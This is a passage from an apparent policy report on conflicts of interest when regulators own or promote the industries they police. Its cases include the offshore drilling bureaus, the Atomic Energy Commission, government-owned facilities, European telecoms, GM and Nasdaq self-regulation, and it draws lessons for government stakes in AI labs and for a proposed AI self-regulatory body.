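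The National Commission had warned that Salazar's plan did not go far enough. It wanted a safety agency inside the Interior Department but independent of the department's leadership, run by an engineer with a fixed term of five or six years. Industry fees would fund the agency, so its budget would not depend on how much politicians cared about safety. The fees would be compulsory, unlike those an AI developer pays an evaluator, and a company could not hire a more lenient inspector instead.

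Congress never created that agency, and the safety bureau remained open to political pressure. In 2019, under a president who wanted more drilling, it relaxed parts of a well-control rule it had adopted in 2016. The bureau didn't collect royalties or sell leases itself, but its director reported to an Interior secretary who wanted the royalties and the lease sales.

On 10 July 2026 the Interior Department merged its leasing and safety bureaus again. In *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, Secretary Doug Burgum argued that the split had duplicated managers and computer systems. He attributed the disaster mainly to the companies' operational failures, not to MMS's structure. He kept royalty collection separate to avoid conflicts of interest. But he also expected the merger to serve the Trump administration's "energy dominance" priorities, which suggests the new agency will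 have to promote drilling as well as police it.

Democrats and environmental groups objected to the merger, according to *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026). *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), from Rep. Jared Huffman's office, describes a request for the GAO to investigate. Juliette Kayyem, a homeland security official during the spill, told E&E News that when the two jobs are together, "the push to focus on the licensing starts to overwhelm" (*Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*). Carrigan's findings suggest that the merger may change less than either side expects, because the bureaus never fully separated.

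*Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* (Patteson, 2026) reports that, within two months, the merged agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, was leaving for Halliburton, which had cemented the Macondo well. Such moves are usually legal, but they can give a regulator a personal reason to stay on good terms with the industry, no matter how the government organizes its agencies.

### The Atomic Energy Commission's two duties

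The AEC had less of a financial stake than MMS but a stronger duty to promote the industry it regulated. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors and required the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it. The AEC paid for research on reactor designs, helped utilities build early plants, and charged them for enriching the uranium they used as fuel. Its commissioners did not share in any utility's profits. Their stake was mainly reputational, since the AEC had spent years telling the country that nuclear power would be safe and cheap.

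From 1961 the AEC's regulatory staff were separate from the staff who developed reactors. The same commissioners remained in charge of both.

### The emergency cooling hearings

The best-documented conflict between the AEC's two duties concerned emergency cooling. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency systems have to flood the core quickly or the fuel may melt. By the late 1960s reactors had become so large that the AEC could no longer assume that the surrounding building would contain a melted core, so public safety depended on the emergency water reaching the fuel.

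In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers at the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) laboratory in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small, electrically heated model of a reactor with a broken pipe. Steam pushed most of the emergency water out through the break before it could cool the core. The AEC and the manufacturers replied, reasonably, that the model was too small and simple to show what a real reactor would do. But the AEC had licensed real reactors largely on the basis of computer calculations, with no full-scale test to support them.

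In June 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued temporary standards for reactors' emergency cooling systems, under which calculations had to show that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,300°F. Two of its regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had advised against this because they thought nobody could predict the systems' performance well enough to license plants. Critics led by the Union of Concerned Scientists then challenged one plant after another, and the AEC held a national hearing to settle the issue. The hearing opened in January 1972, ran into 1973 and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

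The hearing brought out Rosen and Colmar's objections, similar doubts among scientists at the AEC's laboratories, and the question of who paid for safety research. The regulators had no research programme of their own, so they depended on the division that developed reactors. Its director, Milton Shaw, thought ordinary water-cooled reactors were a mature technology and that their makers should pay for any further tests. He preferred to spend the AEC's money on the breeder reactor, a new type that would produce more fuel than it used. In September 1972 Robert Gillette reported in the journal *Science* that laboratory researchers complained that Shaw's division had cut or delayed safety studies.

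The people who wanted more reactors controlled the money for finding out whether existing ones were safe, and the regulators could not overrule them. This is better evidence against a dual mandate than anything in the MMS case, but it does not show that Shaw wanted to hide a danger. He may have believed that the breeder was a better use of public money, and the president and Congress also supported the breeder.

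In December 1973, the AEC tightened the standards by lowering the limit to 2,200°F and requiring more cautious calculations. Larger tests in Idaho, with a real nuclear core, later showed that the emergency water did reach the fuel and kept it cooler than those calculations predicted. The AEC was probably right that the systems would work, but it had licensed reactors before it had good evidence.

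### What the AEC's regulators were afraid of

Workload explains part of the AEC's behaviour. Between 1965 and 1970 its licensing and inspection work grew by about 600%, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%. The staff also relied on reactor manufacturers for many of the calculations they had to judge. Utilities complained of delays, as did the AEC's congressional oversight committee, which strongly favoured nuclear power. A regulator with no duty to promote the industry would have faced the same problems.

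Workload is a weaker explanation for a memo that Joseph Hendrie, a senior regulator, wrote in September 1972. Stephen Hanauer, a senior AEC safety adviser, had suggested that the AEC stop accepting containments that use water to condense steam after an accident, a design that allows a smaller, cheaper building. Hendrie found the suggestion attractive in some ways, but wrote that reversing the policy at that time "could well be the end of nuclear power" and would call into question plants that already had licences.

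Hendrie also had ordinary reasons to hesitate, since experts widely accepted the design and a sudden ban would have been disruptive even if it had not threatened the industry's survival. But Hendrie, a regulator, also cited the future of nuclear power, which was the responsibility of the AEC's developers. Neither he nor the AEC stood to gain or lose money from the decision, so the case shows how a duty to promote a technology, or loyalty to it, can affect a safety decision without a financial stake. It cannot show how much worse the problem would have been if the AEC had also owned shares in the utilities.

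### The split of 1974

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Reactor development and nuclear weapons went to a new research agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety in January 1975. Critics of nuclear power favoured the change, and so did supporters, partly because the oil crisis had made supporters want an agency that could concentrate on developing energy.

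The law gave the NRC its own research office to address the problem that the cooling hearings had exposed. The NRC's five commissioners would serve fixed terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. When Salazar broke up MMS by departmental order, he gave the offshore safety bureau no comparable protection.

Most staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) came from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found signs that the AEC's old attitude of promoting nuclear power still influenced the NRC's work.

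A case from 2001 is more surprising, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had by then been independent for a generation, with no duty to promote the industry and no share in the plant's income. Its staff suspected dangerous cracks at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio and wanted it shut down for inspection by the end of the year. The owner asked for more time, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a cavity the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had waited largely because it wanted to reduce the owner's financial losses.

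### The charge of excessive caution

Other critics make the opposite complaint, that the NRC became too cautious once it had no reason to care whether anyone built a reactor. If a reactor never opens, a coal plant may keep running, and the NRC does not have to count the deaths from the plant's smoke. President Trump adopted this argument in May 2025, when he ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. He noted in the order that only two of the reactors the NRC had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation.

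That figure exaggerates the NRC's responsibility, because utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978. Electricity demand had grown more slowly than they expected, interest rates had risen, and they were cancelling reactors they had already ordered. Construction costs had started to rise for plants begun in the late 1960s, before the NRC existed. The two new reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, received their licences in 2012 after a review of about four years. Building them took until 2024 and cost more than twice the original estimate, mostly because of problems with design, suppliers and construction.

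Critics have a stronger case about new reactor designs than about existing plants. Since the 1980s the NRC has generally had to show that a new requirement for an existing plant is worth its cost, unless the plant would otherwise fall below the basic legal standard of safety. It has also extended the licences of most American reactors by 20 years. The developer of an unfamiliar reactor has no such record to rely on. It also pays the NRC by the hour for its review, so the developer pays for any extra questions and the NRC recovers its expenses.

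Congress responded in 2024 with the ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to rewrite its mission so that regulation would be efficient and would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. The new mission gives the NRC a reason to care about delay, but it does not give the agency a share of the industry's profits or make it responsible for the industry's success, as the AEC was.

Threats to the NRC's independence may now be a bigger problem than its legal duties. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said the president had no cause. A commissioner who expects to lose the job for approving too few reactors has a personal reason to promote nuclear power, even though Congress took that duty away from the regulator in 1974.

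## Studies of governments that regulate what they own

The country had only one AEC, so nobody can say how the agency would have handled emergency cooling without a duty to promote nuclear power. Researchers can make better comparisons where a government regulates many similar facilities, only some of them publicly owned. If regulators favor publicly owned facilities, those facilities should be punished less often than private ones that break the same rules.

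### Power plants, hospitals and waterworks

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, made this comparison for two American laws, the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the standards under both, and the states do much of the enforcement. The air data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. The water data covered 4,277 utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Konisky and Teodoro adjusted for state, year, facility size, past violations and county income.

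| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an air pollution rule during the year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Committed a high-priority air violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Breached health rules for drinking water | 14% more violations | Yes |
| Failed to test or report water quality properly | 29% more violations | Yes |
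| Received any sanction for an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Received a fine for an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Faced formal action for a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The differences in violations are small in absolute terms. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke an air rule in a typical year, and public ownership added roughly one percentage point. The average public water utility committed 0.02 more health violations a year than a private one, or one extra violation every 50 years.

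The penalties are better evidence of whether regulators were lenient, though only one of the three results is clear. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the water result still counts as evidence because their data include nearly every large utility in the country. But chance can produce a gap even in nearly complete data. If ownership made no difference, a gap as large as the one they found would still appear nearly one time in five.

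A more basic limitation of the study as evidence about financial stakes is that the regulators mostly did not own the facilities. Local governments owned 87% of the public power plants and 95% of the public water utilities. The EPA earns nothing when a city saves money on its waterworks, so a wish to protect an investment can hardly explain any leniency toward the city. Public facilities may also differ from private ones in ways the researchers could not measure. For example, the researchers did not adjust for a power plant's age or fuel. When they extended the air comparison to every type of large polluter, public facilities still broke the rules slightly more often, but the difference was no longer significant.

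### Why fining a public body is hard

Konisky and Teodoro attribute the leniency to politics. In their theory, a regulator punishes a violation when ignoring it would do the regulator more political damage than punishing it, and punishing a public body does more political damage than punishing a private company. A city pays a fine out of taxes or water bills, so the penalty falls on the people the regulator is supposed to protect. The regulator also can't realistically threaten to close the waterworks, because the city would have no water. Konisky and Teodoro remark that the EPA could hardly shut down the US Navy for polluting.

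Public bodies also have allies who can overrule the regulator. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, lost a series of court decisions over whether its Tellico Dam broke environmental law, but Congress then exempted the dam. Regulators may also sympathise with the managers of public bodies as fellow public servants, or depend on the services those bodies provide.

The same theory explains why public bodies would break the rules more often in the first place. A private water company can usually recover the cost of a new filter from its customers, while a mayor has to persuade voters to accept higher bills. A private company caught breaking the law may also lose investors or customers, a risk a city waterworks does not face.

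Most of this would not apply to a company in which the government owned a few percent. If a regulator fined an AI lab $100 million and the government owned 5% of it, the government would receive $100 million and lose $5 million as a shareholder. The other owners would bear the remaining $95 million, so the fine would still hurt the people who control the lab. But a government that relied on one lab's models for its defence would find it hard to suspend them even if it owned no shares.

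Konisky warned against reading his study as a simple case for privatisation, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). Private ownership can also bring problems, such as less accountability and overspending on infrastructure. He suggested that public agencies might instead need stronger incentives and more help to comply.

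### Public owners that did as well or better

However, Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec, who also studied American water systems, concluded in 2008 that public and private systems complied about equally well, other things being equal. Konisky and Teodoro reply that Wallsten and Kosec's analysis contains several differences between the two groups, and that the two studies' results broadly agree after allowing for differences in method.

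*Regulating Government* (Davies and Probst, 2001) reported that public bodies made up two thirds of the major facilities in significant violation of the Clean Water Act. That share can mislead, because many of the largest dischargers into American rivers are municipal sewage works. Public bodies would therefore account for much of the total even if they behaved no worse than private companies.

In some industries, state-owned firms have been safer. In China in the early 2000s, small township and village coal mines had several times as many deaths per tonne of coal as large state-owned mines. The state mines had better machinery, which may have mattered more than ownership.

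The TVA, which escaped the law over its dam, faced a stricter regulator for its nuclear reactors. In 1985 it shut down all five of its working reactors because of safety problems. It needed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's agreement to restart them, and none ran again until 1988. The federal government owned the reactors and lost their income for three years, but the commissioners were protected from dismissal.

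### Telephone prices in Europe

European telephone companies offer a more direct test of whether independence matters, because national governments both owned shares in them and appointed their regulators. When the European Union opened its telephone markets to competition in the 1990s, many governments still owned all or part of their country's former monopoly. When a customer of a new company called someone on the old network, the new company had to pay the former monopoly for each minute. A high price increased the former monopoly's revenue and its rivals' costs, which made the government's shares more valuable.

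In *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (2006), Geoff Edwards and Leonard Waverman studied these prices from 1997 to 2003 in the 15 countries that then belonged to the EU. They scored each regulator's formal independence from government out of 12. A regulator scored higher if, for example, its members had fixed terms, it was funded by industry fees instead of the government's budget, or parliament had a say in appointments.

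With a regulator of average independence, a fully state-owned company could charge about 0.38 eurocents a minute more than one with no state ownership, which is more than a third of the average price of 1.07 eurocents. One additional point of independence reduced this advantage by 0.34 eurocents, nearly all of it. In a simpler version of the calculation, the advantage was 0.46 eurocents and each point reduced it by 0.20, so removing it would take two or three more points.

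A regulator's independence made no clear difference to prices where the government owned no shares. That fits with governments protecting their investments, because a government without shares has less reason to pressure the regulator. The 1998 figures show this pattern and how many exceptions it has.

| Country, 1998 | State's share of the former monopoly | Regulator's independence (out of 12) | Price per minute (eurocents) |
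|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 100% | 1.5 | 1.82 |
| Luxembourg | 100% | 4.5 | 2.23 |
| Finland | 100% | 5.5 | 1.80 |
| Sweden | 100% | 7.75 | 1.09 |
| Spain | 0% | 6.75 | 1.50 |
| Denmark | 0% | 5.75 | 0.98 |
| United Kingdom | 0% | 5.75 | 0.58 |

Sweden had the most independent regulator and by far the lowest price of the four countries with full state ownership. Spain's former monopoly charged more than Sweden's, even though the Spanish government owned none of it.

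The chief weakness is that the 101 observations come from only 15 countries, whose rules and prices did not change every year. The result on ownership comes largely from comparing countries, so some other difference between, for example, Austria and Britain could be responsible. Edwards and Waverman had no direct data on the cost of running each network, so they used the share of people living in cities as a substitute. Because they worried that something unmeasured might affect both independence and prices, they based their preferred estimates on whether a regulator's independence score fell in the bottom, middle or top third. But the thirds come from the same scores, so this may not have solved the problem.

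Formal rules are also an imperfect guide to a regulator's independence. Britain's rules scored below average, although most experts considered its telecoms regulator the model for Europe. Edwards and Waverman suspected that countries with a weak tradition of leaving regulators alone wrote more formal protections to reassure investors.

In Australia, state-owned electricity distribution companies similarly had higher regulated asset values and prices than private ones. Both sets of results concern money, however, and officials might be more willing to allow slightly higher phone prices than a danger to life. But few outsiders can check a safety judgment the way rivals can see a price and complain about it.

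### General Motors under the Treasury

From July 2009 to December 2013, the US government both owned shares in General Motors (GM) and regulated the safety of its cars. The Treasury received about 61% of the company when it reorganised in bankruptcy, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, was responsible for finding defects in GM's cars.

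Two months after the final sale, GM began recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and stopped the airbags from inflating. By June 2015, investigators and claims officials had linked the defect to more than 110 deaths.

Critics found the timing suspicious. Peter Flaherty of the National Legal and Policy Center asked Congress to examine whether government ownership had influenced the response, according to Roll Call's *Critics of GM Bailout Wonder Whether Government Ownership Hindered Response* (2014). When reporters asked Attorney General Eric Holder the same question, he replied, "I'm not sure that is necessarily true." A partisan commentary in The Federalist, *GM Sure Recalled A Lot Of Cars Right After The Feds Sold* (2014), added that NHTSA had spent the years of government ownership "harassing Toyota",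 one of GM's main competitors.

The department's inspector general examined how NHTSA had missed the defect and told the Senate that the agency had considered an investigation in November 2007, about twenty months before the Treasury owned any of GM (Scovel, 2015, *NHTSA's Efforts To Identify Safety-Related Vehicle Defects*). A senior official wanted to "jump on" the problem because people had died. But the panel that decided against investigating wrongly believed that the airbags had failed to inflate because the drivers were not wearing seatbelts and the cars had left the road. An NHTSA investigator also argued that the cars drew no more airbag complaints than similar models. The panel asked staff to keep watching the problem, but the employee assigned to do so left in 2008 and nobody took over.

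NHTSA missed more chances while the government owned shares in GM. In February 2010 two employees read a report on a Chevrolet Cobalt crash in which the airbags had not inflated, and neither passed on the findings. Later that year another employee suggested reopening the 2007 proposal, then dropped the idea because the rate of complaints was falling. In 2012 GM started sending some reports in a file format that NHTSA's software could not read, and the agency did not notice until after the recall.

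According to Scovel's testimony, NHTSA received 926 complaints about the affected GM cars between the start of 2013 and the recall, and passed only 3% of them on for closer review, compared with about 10% of complaints in general. The low rate may reflect how NHTSA screened complaints rather than favouritism. A single employee sorted the complaints about every make of car, roughly 330 a day, and spent seconds on each. He also set aside complaints that he thought an earlier recall already covered. The specialists who read the remaining GM complaints did not fully understand when the airbags were supposed to inflate.

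Scovel blamed incomplete data, poor statistics, and untrained and badly supervised staff, and did not name government ownership as a cause. The problems he found would have affected NHTSA's work on other carmakers too. This is reassuring but does not rule out political pressure, because he was reviewing the agency's procedures and not looking for such pressure. Of the 32 proposals for investigating cars and light trucks that NHTSA turned down in 2013, 18 had no written justification, so any improper reason would have been hard to trace.

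Republicans in Congress had less reason than the administration to protect the bailout's reputation. The majority staff of one House committee also investigated, and concluded that NHTSA should have found the defect seven years before the recall, according to PBS's *Safety agency mishandled GM recall, House panel says* (2014). The government did not yet own any of GM at that time. The staff blamed the agency for misunderstanding how cars worked, failing to share information and lacking accountability.

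### The Volt fire and the missing comparison

An earlier case fits the suspicion better. In June 2011 a Chevrolet Volt, GM's new electric car, caught fire three weeks after NHTSA crash-tested it, but NHTSA did not open a public investigation until November. The House Oversight Committee's *Volt Vehicle Fire* (2012) lists a House Republican staff report called "Government Motors" among its hearing documents. Bloomberg News' *Volt Delay Shows Unnatural Obama GM Ties, Republicans Say* reports that Republicans asked whether the government had delayed the news to protect its shares in GM. NHTSA's head, David Strickland, told the hearing that the agency had "pulled no punches", according to AP's *U.S. Regulator*.

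Kane (2012), a safety consultant and frequent critic of NHTSA, offers another explanation in *What Doesn't NHTSA Want You to Know About Auto Safety?* He wrote that the agency kept most of its investigations secret, largely because of constant pressure from the industry. In 2004, when the government owned no part of GM, NHTSA fined the company $1 million over defective windscreen wipers, and the public learned of it only when a campaign group obtained the documents. NHTSA had opened eight investigations into sudden acceleration in Toyota's cars since 2003 and closed them without finding a defect. It became tougher on Toyota after a crash in August 2009 killed four people and broadcasters repeatedly played a recording of their emergency call.

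NHTSA also acted against GM while the Treasury was its majority owner. In January 2010 the agency opened an investigation into Cobalts that could suddenly lose their power steering, and GM recalled about 1.3 million cars that March.

These examples cannot show whether NHTSA was more lenient with GM on average. That would require comparing its treatment of GM and other carmakers during the years of government ownership and afterwards. NHTSA is short of staff and has to choose which reports to pursue (Damavandi and Astvansh, 2024), so a neglected complaint about GM is not in itself a sign of favouritism. Records of recalls and complaints go back far enough for a comparison, but nobody appears to have used them to test the effect of the Treasury's shares. The comparison would also need to account for lobbying, because carmakers that spend more on it tend to face fewer mandatory recalls.

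### From majority ownership to a 5% stake

Most of this evidence concerns much larger stakes than the US government holds in Intel or has discussed taking in OpenAI. Governments fully owned the public facilities in Konisky and Teodoro's study. The Treasury initially owned most of GM. In nearly half of Edwards and Waverman's observations, the state owned at least 50% of the telephone company.

The telephone data do include some smaller stakes. Edwards and Waverman assume in their main calculation that the bias grows in proportion to the state's share. If so, a 5% stake with a regulator of average independence would have raised the price by about 0.02 eurocents a minute, or 2%. They also tried a version that counted only whether the state owned at least half, and it fitted the data almost as well. If that version is right, a 5% stake might have no effect. The data provide little basis for choosing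 between the two, because in both 1998 and 2003 Italy was the only country with a stake above zero but below 10%. Italy's prices were lower than average in both years, though by 2003 it also had the most independent regulator on paper.

A small stake could also matter more than its percentage suggests. A president who has boasted about an investment, as in the ChemCo story, may protect it whatever its size. A smaller percentage can also be worth more money. In January 2012 the Treasury's remaining GM shares, more than a quarter of the company, were worth about $12 billion. The proposed 5% of OpenAI would have been worth $42.6 billion, so a 10% fall in OpenAI's price would have cost the government over three times as much as the same fall in GM's.

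The telephone study measures the kind of favouritism most relevant to AI. A high price for using the old network helped the state's company at its competitors' expense. A government with a stake only in OpenAI could similarly favour it by testing Anthropic's models more harshly. The GM case is a poorer guide to AI because NHTSA was searching for a hidden fault in cars already on the road, whereas an official deciding whether to delay a new AI model would know which company would lose money and roughly how much.

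Edwards and Waverman's results on independence are more worrying for AI than their results on ownership. The American testing centre would score lower on their scale because it has a single head and is funded from the federal budget. It also answers to the same cabinet secretary as the officials who hold the Intel stake, whereas NHTSA and the Treasury answered to different secretaries. Even a modest stake in a lab might therefore influence the centre more than the telephone data would predict for a regulator of average independence.

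## Stock exchanges and dealers that regulated themselves

For most of the twentieth century, brokers and dealers in American finance ran the bodies that regulated them. These bodies, called self-regulatory organizations (SROs), write and enforce rules for their own members under the supervision of a government agency. In 2026 the head of Google DeepMind and the US Treasury secretary both backed a similar body for AI.

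### How an SRO works

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) names three key features of a supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO): compulsory membership, industry funding, and a government agency that can direct or veto what the SRO does. In the securities industry, that agency is the SEC. An SRO's rules have the force of law for its members. The SRO can investigate, fine, or expel members, who can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

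The SEC set out the case for self-regulation in its 1996 report on the Nasdaq market. People who work in an industry understand it and can respond quickly to problems, and they can hold each other to higher ethical standards than the law requires. The government also needs fewer staff, and members' fees, rather than taxes, pay for much of the policing. But the SEC acknowledged that a self-regulatory organisation might favour the industry over the investing public. This conflict of interest is built in, because members make more money under lax rules than under strict ones.

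### The missing odd eighths

Congress extended self-regulation to dealers outside the stock exchanges in 1938, and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) began work the next year. In 1971 the NASD founded Nasdaq, an electronic stock market, and then both owned the market and policed the dealers who traded there.

A Nasdaq dealer posted a bid, the price at which the dealer would buy a share, and a higher ask, the price at which the dealer would sell one. Small investors usually had to sell at the highest bid or buy at the lowest ask that any dealer posted. The gap between those two prices, called the spread, was a cost to investors and income for dealers. Most prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents.

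Suppose the best bid for a share is $20 and the best ask is $20.25. A dealer who wants more business could offer to sell at $20 1/8, which would halve the spread to 12.5 cents. But if no dealer will quote an odd number of eighths, the spread can't be narrower than 25 cents. An investor who buys 1,000 shares and sells them again before the quotes change loses $250 instead of $125.

Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that dealers almost never quoted odd eighths in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks, including Apple. Trading volume and the other usual influences on spreads did not explain this, and the two professors suspected that the dealers had a tacit agreement.

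The NASD's chief operating officer, Richard Ketchum, called the study "irresponsible" and slanderous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Suggests Collusion Among Brokerage Firms* (1994). But once newspapers reported the findings, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using odd eighths, and spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. The same happened with Apple on the next trading day. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994), in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that virtually all dealers in Apple and Microsoft changed their quotes in unison.

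Some economists doubted that the dealers had colluded. More than 500 firms made markets on Nasdaq and a new one could join easily, so any agreement should have been hard to keep. The Financial Economists Roundtable, a group of senior academics, was sceptical for similar reasons. Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, attributed the avoidance to the habit of sending orders to a favoured dealer, who then matched the best price on the screen, so a dealer who offered a better price might not win any extra business.

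The argument continued for years, and both sides had paid experts. *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq* (Barclay, 1997) found that when stocks without odd eighths moved to another exchange, the spreads investors actually paid fell by about two thirds. Barclay was a consultant to investors suing the dealers. *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?* (Benston, 2007) re-examined such moves and attributed the larger fall to 21 thinly traded stocks with very wide spreads. The NASD had hired Benston in 1995 to review the original studies, though he wrote that nobody had paid for the 2007 paper.

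The SEC had better evidence than either of them, because it could demand the dealers' records. Its staff reviewed thousands of hours of taped telephone calls and questioned traders under oath. Dealers had called to complain when others quoted odd eighths in stocks customarily quoted in even eighths, and had sometimes refused to trade with them. Yet dealers used odd and even eighths almost equally on Instinet, a private trading system whose prices did not affect what they charged the public. Godek's theory does not explain why dealers would harass a competitor for offering a better price. The dealers eventually paid more than $900 million to settle the investors' lawsuit.

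### What the NASD already knew

The NASD had known about the practice for years. In June 1990 its Trading Committee discussed the narrower spreads on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), and one member described Nasdaq's quoting habits as an "ethic". Others said a dealer who narrowed a spread could expect telephone calls. The committee left the matter to a traders' association. In June 1992 a senior NASD executive wrote a memo about the missing odd eighths and the pressure on dealers who offered better prices. Top management received it nearly two years before Ketchum attacked the professors' study, but the NASD did not investigate.

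The SEC concluded that the dealers had too much influence over the NASD. They dominated the committees that proposed trading rules, and committees of member firms decided which disciplinary cases could go ahead. The dealers' influence also affected enforcement. They hated that some small firms used an automatic system to trade at dealers' posted prices before the dealers could change them, and the NASD devoted substantial resources to finding rule violations by those firms. It also delayed membership applications from new firms that seemed likely to trade the same way.

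Dealers who refused to honour their own posted prices faced less enforcement. From 1991 to 1994, the NASD brought only six formal cases for this against firms that belonged to both the NASD and the NYSE, a group that included the largest dealers. It brought 13 in 1995, after the SEC had started asking questions.

Owning Nasdaq gave the NASD a commercial reason to want narrower spreads, because companies could move their shares to the NYSE if Nasdaq's spreads were too wide. NASD officials urged dealers to narrow their spreads, but they treated wide spreads as a marketing problem. Investigating the cause would have meant accusing the NASD's most powerful members and damaging Nasdaq's reputation.

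### From the NASD to FINRA

The SEC censured the NASD in 1996, and the NASD agreed to reforms without admitting or denying the findings. It split its market and its regulatory work into separate subsidiaries and gave people from outside the industry a majority on its main board. Member firms lost their power to block disciplinary cases. The NASD also committed $100 million over five years to better surveillance and more enforcement staff.

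The reorganisation did not end the dealers' habits. In January 1997, new SEC rules began requiring dealers to show the public some of the better prices they had been offering privately. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) found that even after this change, dealers used odd price steps more often when they could quote anonymously than when rivals could see their names. This suggests they still feared retaliation. In 2005, the SEC published another report criticising the NASD's oversight of Nasdaq.

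The NASD sold its shares in Nasdaq over several years. In 2007 it merged with the part of the NYSE that supervised brokerage firms to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA does not own a stock exchange, so it no longer has to protect a market's reputation while policing the dealers who use it. Its member firms still fund it and hold 10 of the 22 seats on its board, and public governors hold the other 12. The board's chairman in 2026, Scott Curtis, was also chief operating officer of the brokerage firm Raymond James. At FINRA's annual conference that year, he called himself "a firm believer" in self-regulation.

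### The New York Stock Exchange's specialists

The brokers who traded on the NYSE also owned it. Each stock had one specialist, a trader who matched buyers with sellers and traded with their firm's own money when there was no match. Suppose one customer would sell at $20 and another would buy at $20.05. The specialist was supposed to match them, but a dishonest one could buy at $20, sell at $20.05 and keep the five cents. Specialists also traded for themselves ahead of customers whose orders they should have filled first.

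From 1999 to 2003 such trades cost customers more than $158 million, according to the SEC (2005). The exchange's surveillance system caught only a small fraction of the violations, and internal auditors had warned that it was inadequate. Staff ignored many of its alerts. When investigators found clear misconduct, the exchange usually took no action or imposed a trivial penalty. The seven specialist firms agreed in 2004 to pay $242 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *For NYSE Unit, It's Get Tough or Get Out*.

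The SEC had already taken action against the NYSE in June 1999 for failing to stop illegal trading by a different group, the independent floor brokers. Even so, the NYSE left the specialists' abuses largely unchecked from that year until late 2002.

Richard Grasso, the chairman and chief executive of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), was responsible for both its business and its policing. In 2003 the public learned that he was due a pay package of $139.5 million, and he resigned that September. He kept the money after a lawsuit by New York's attorney general failed in 2008. Executives of firms that the NYSE regulated sat on the board that set his pay. Nobody has shown that the pay bought lenient treatment for the specialists, but Grasso had good reason to avoid offending firms whose executives helped set his pay.

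The NYSE then replaced its board with directors from outside the securities industry and separated its regulatory staff from its business. The SEC's 2005 settlement also required the NYSE to pay $20 million for an outside auditor to check the exchange's policing every two years until 2011. The SEC approved the choice of auditor, the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, which sent its reports to both the SEC and the exchange.

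In 2006 the NYSE became part of a profit-making company with public shareholders. This weakened the old conflict of interest, because the traders no longer owned their regulator. But the new shareholders might want to spend less on policing, or to go easy on firms that brought in a lot of trading. The SEC (2006) approved the change only after the new company promised adequate funding for its regulatory arm, a separate nonprofit subsidiary. Much of the subsidiary's work moved to FINRA a year later.

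### Why an SRO prefers lax enforcement

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) explains why a self-regulatory organization (SRO) might choose weak enforcement even when its members compete hard for customers. In the paper's model, a customer hires an agent, such as a broker, and cannot tell whether the agent is honest. The SRO decides how often to investigate agents and how heavily to punish fraud, aiming to make its members as well off as possible.

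In a simplified example with invented numbers, a broker can steal $10 from a sale by lying about the price. If the SRO investigates, a dishonest broker loses both the $10 and the fee. When the SRO investigates half of all sales, a fee of $10 is just enough to keep the broker honest, because stealing gives an even chance of $20 or nothing, which is worth no more on average than a certain $10. A rival who offered to work for $5 would gain by stealing, so a sensible customer would refuse the offer, and competition can't push the fee below $10.

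If the SRO investigated 80% of sales, a fee of $2.50 would be enough to keep brokers honest. The members gain from weaker enforcement, even if nobody steals anything, because it raises the fee that customers have to pay for honesty. They would not want to end investigations completely, because the necessary fee would be so high that customers would stop hiring brokers.

Suppose the government can also investigate sales, at a cost of $20 each, and wants to keep the combined cost to customers and taxpayers low. Raising the share of sales investigated from 50% to about 71% would cost the government just over $4 per sale and cut the broker's fee by almost $6, so it would step in. Beyond 71%, extra investigations would cost more than they saved. DeMarzo and colleagues find that an SRO facing such a threat enforces its rules just enough to keep the government from stepping in. In this example,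 the SRO would investigate 71% of sales itself, the government might never have to open a case, and brokers would earn about $4 per sale instead of $10.

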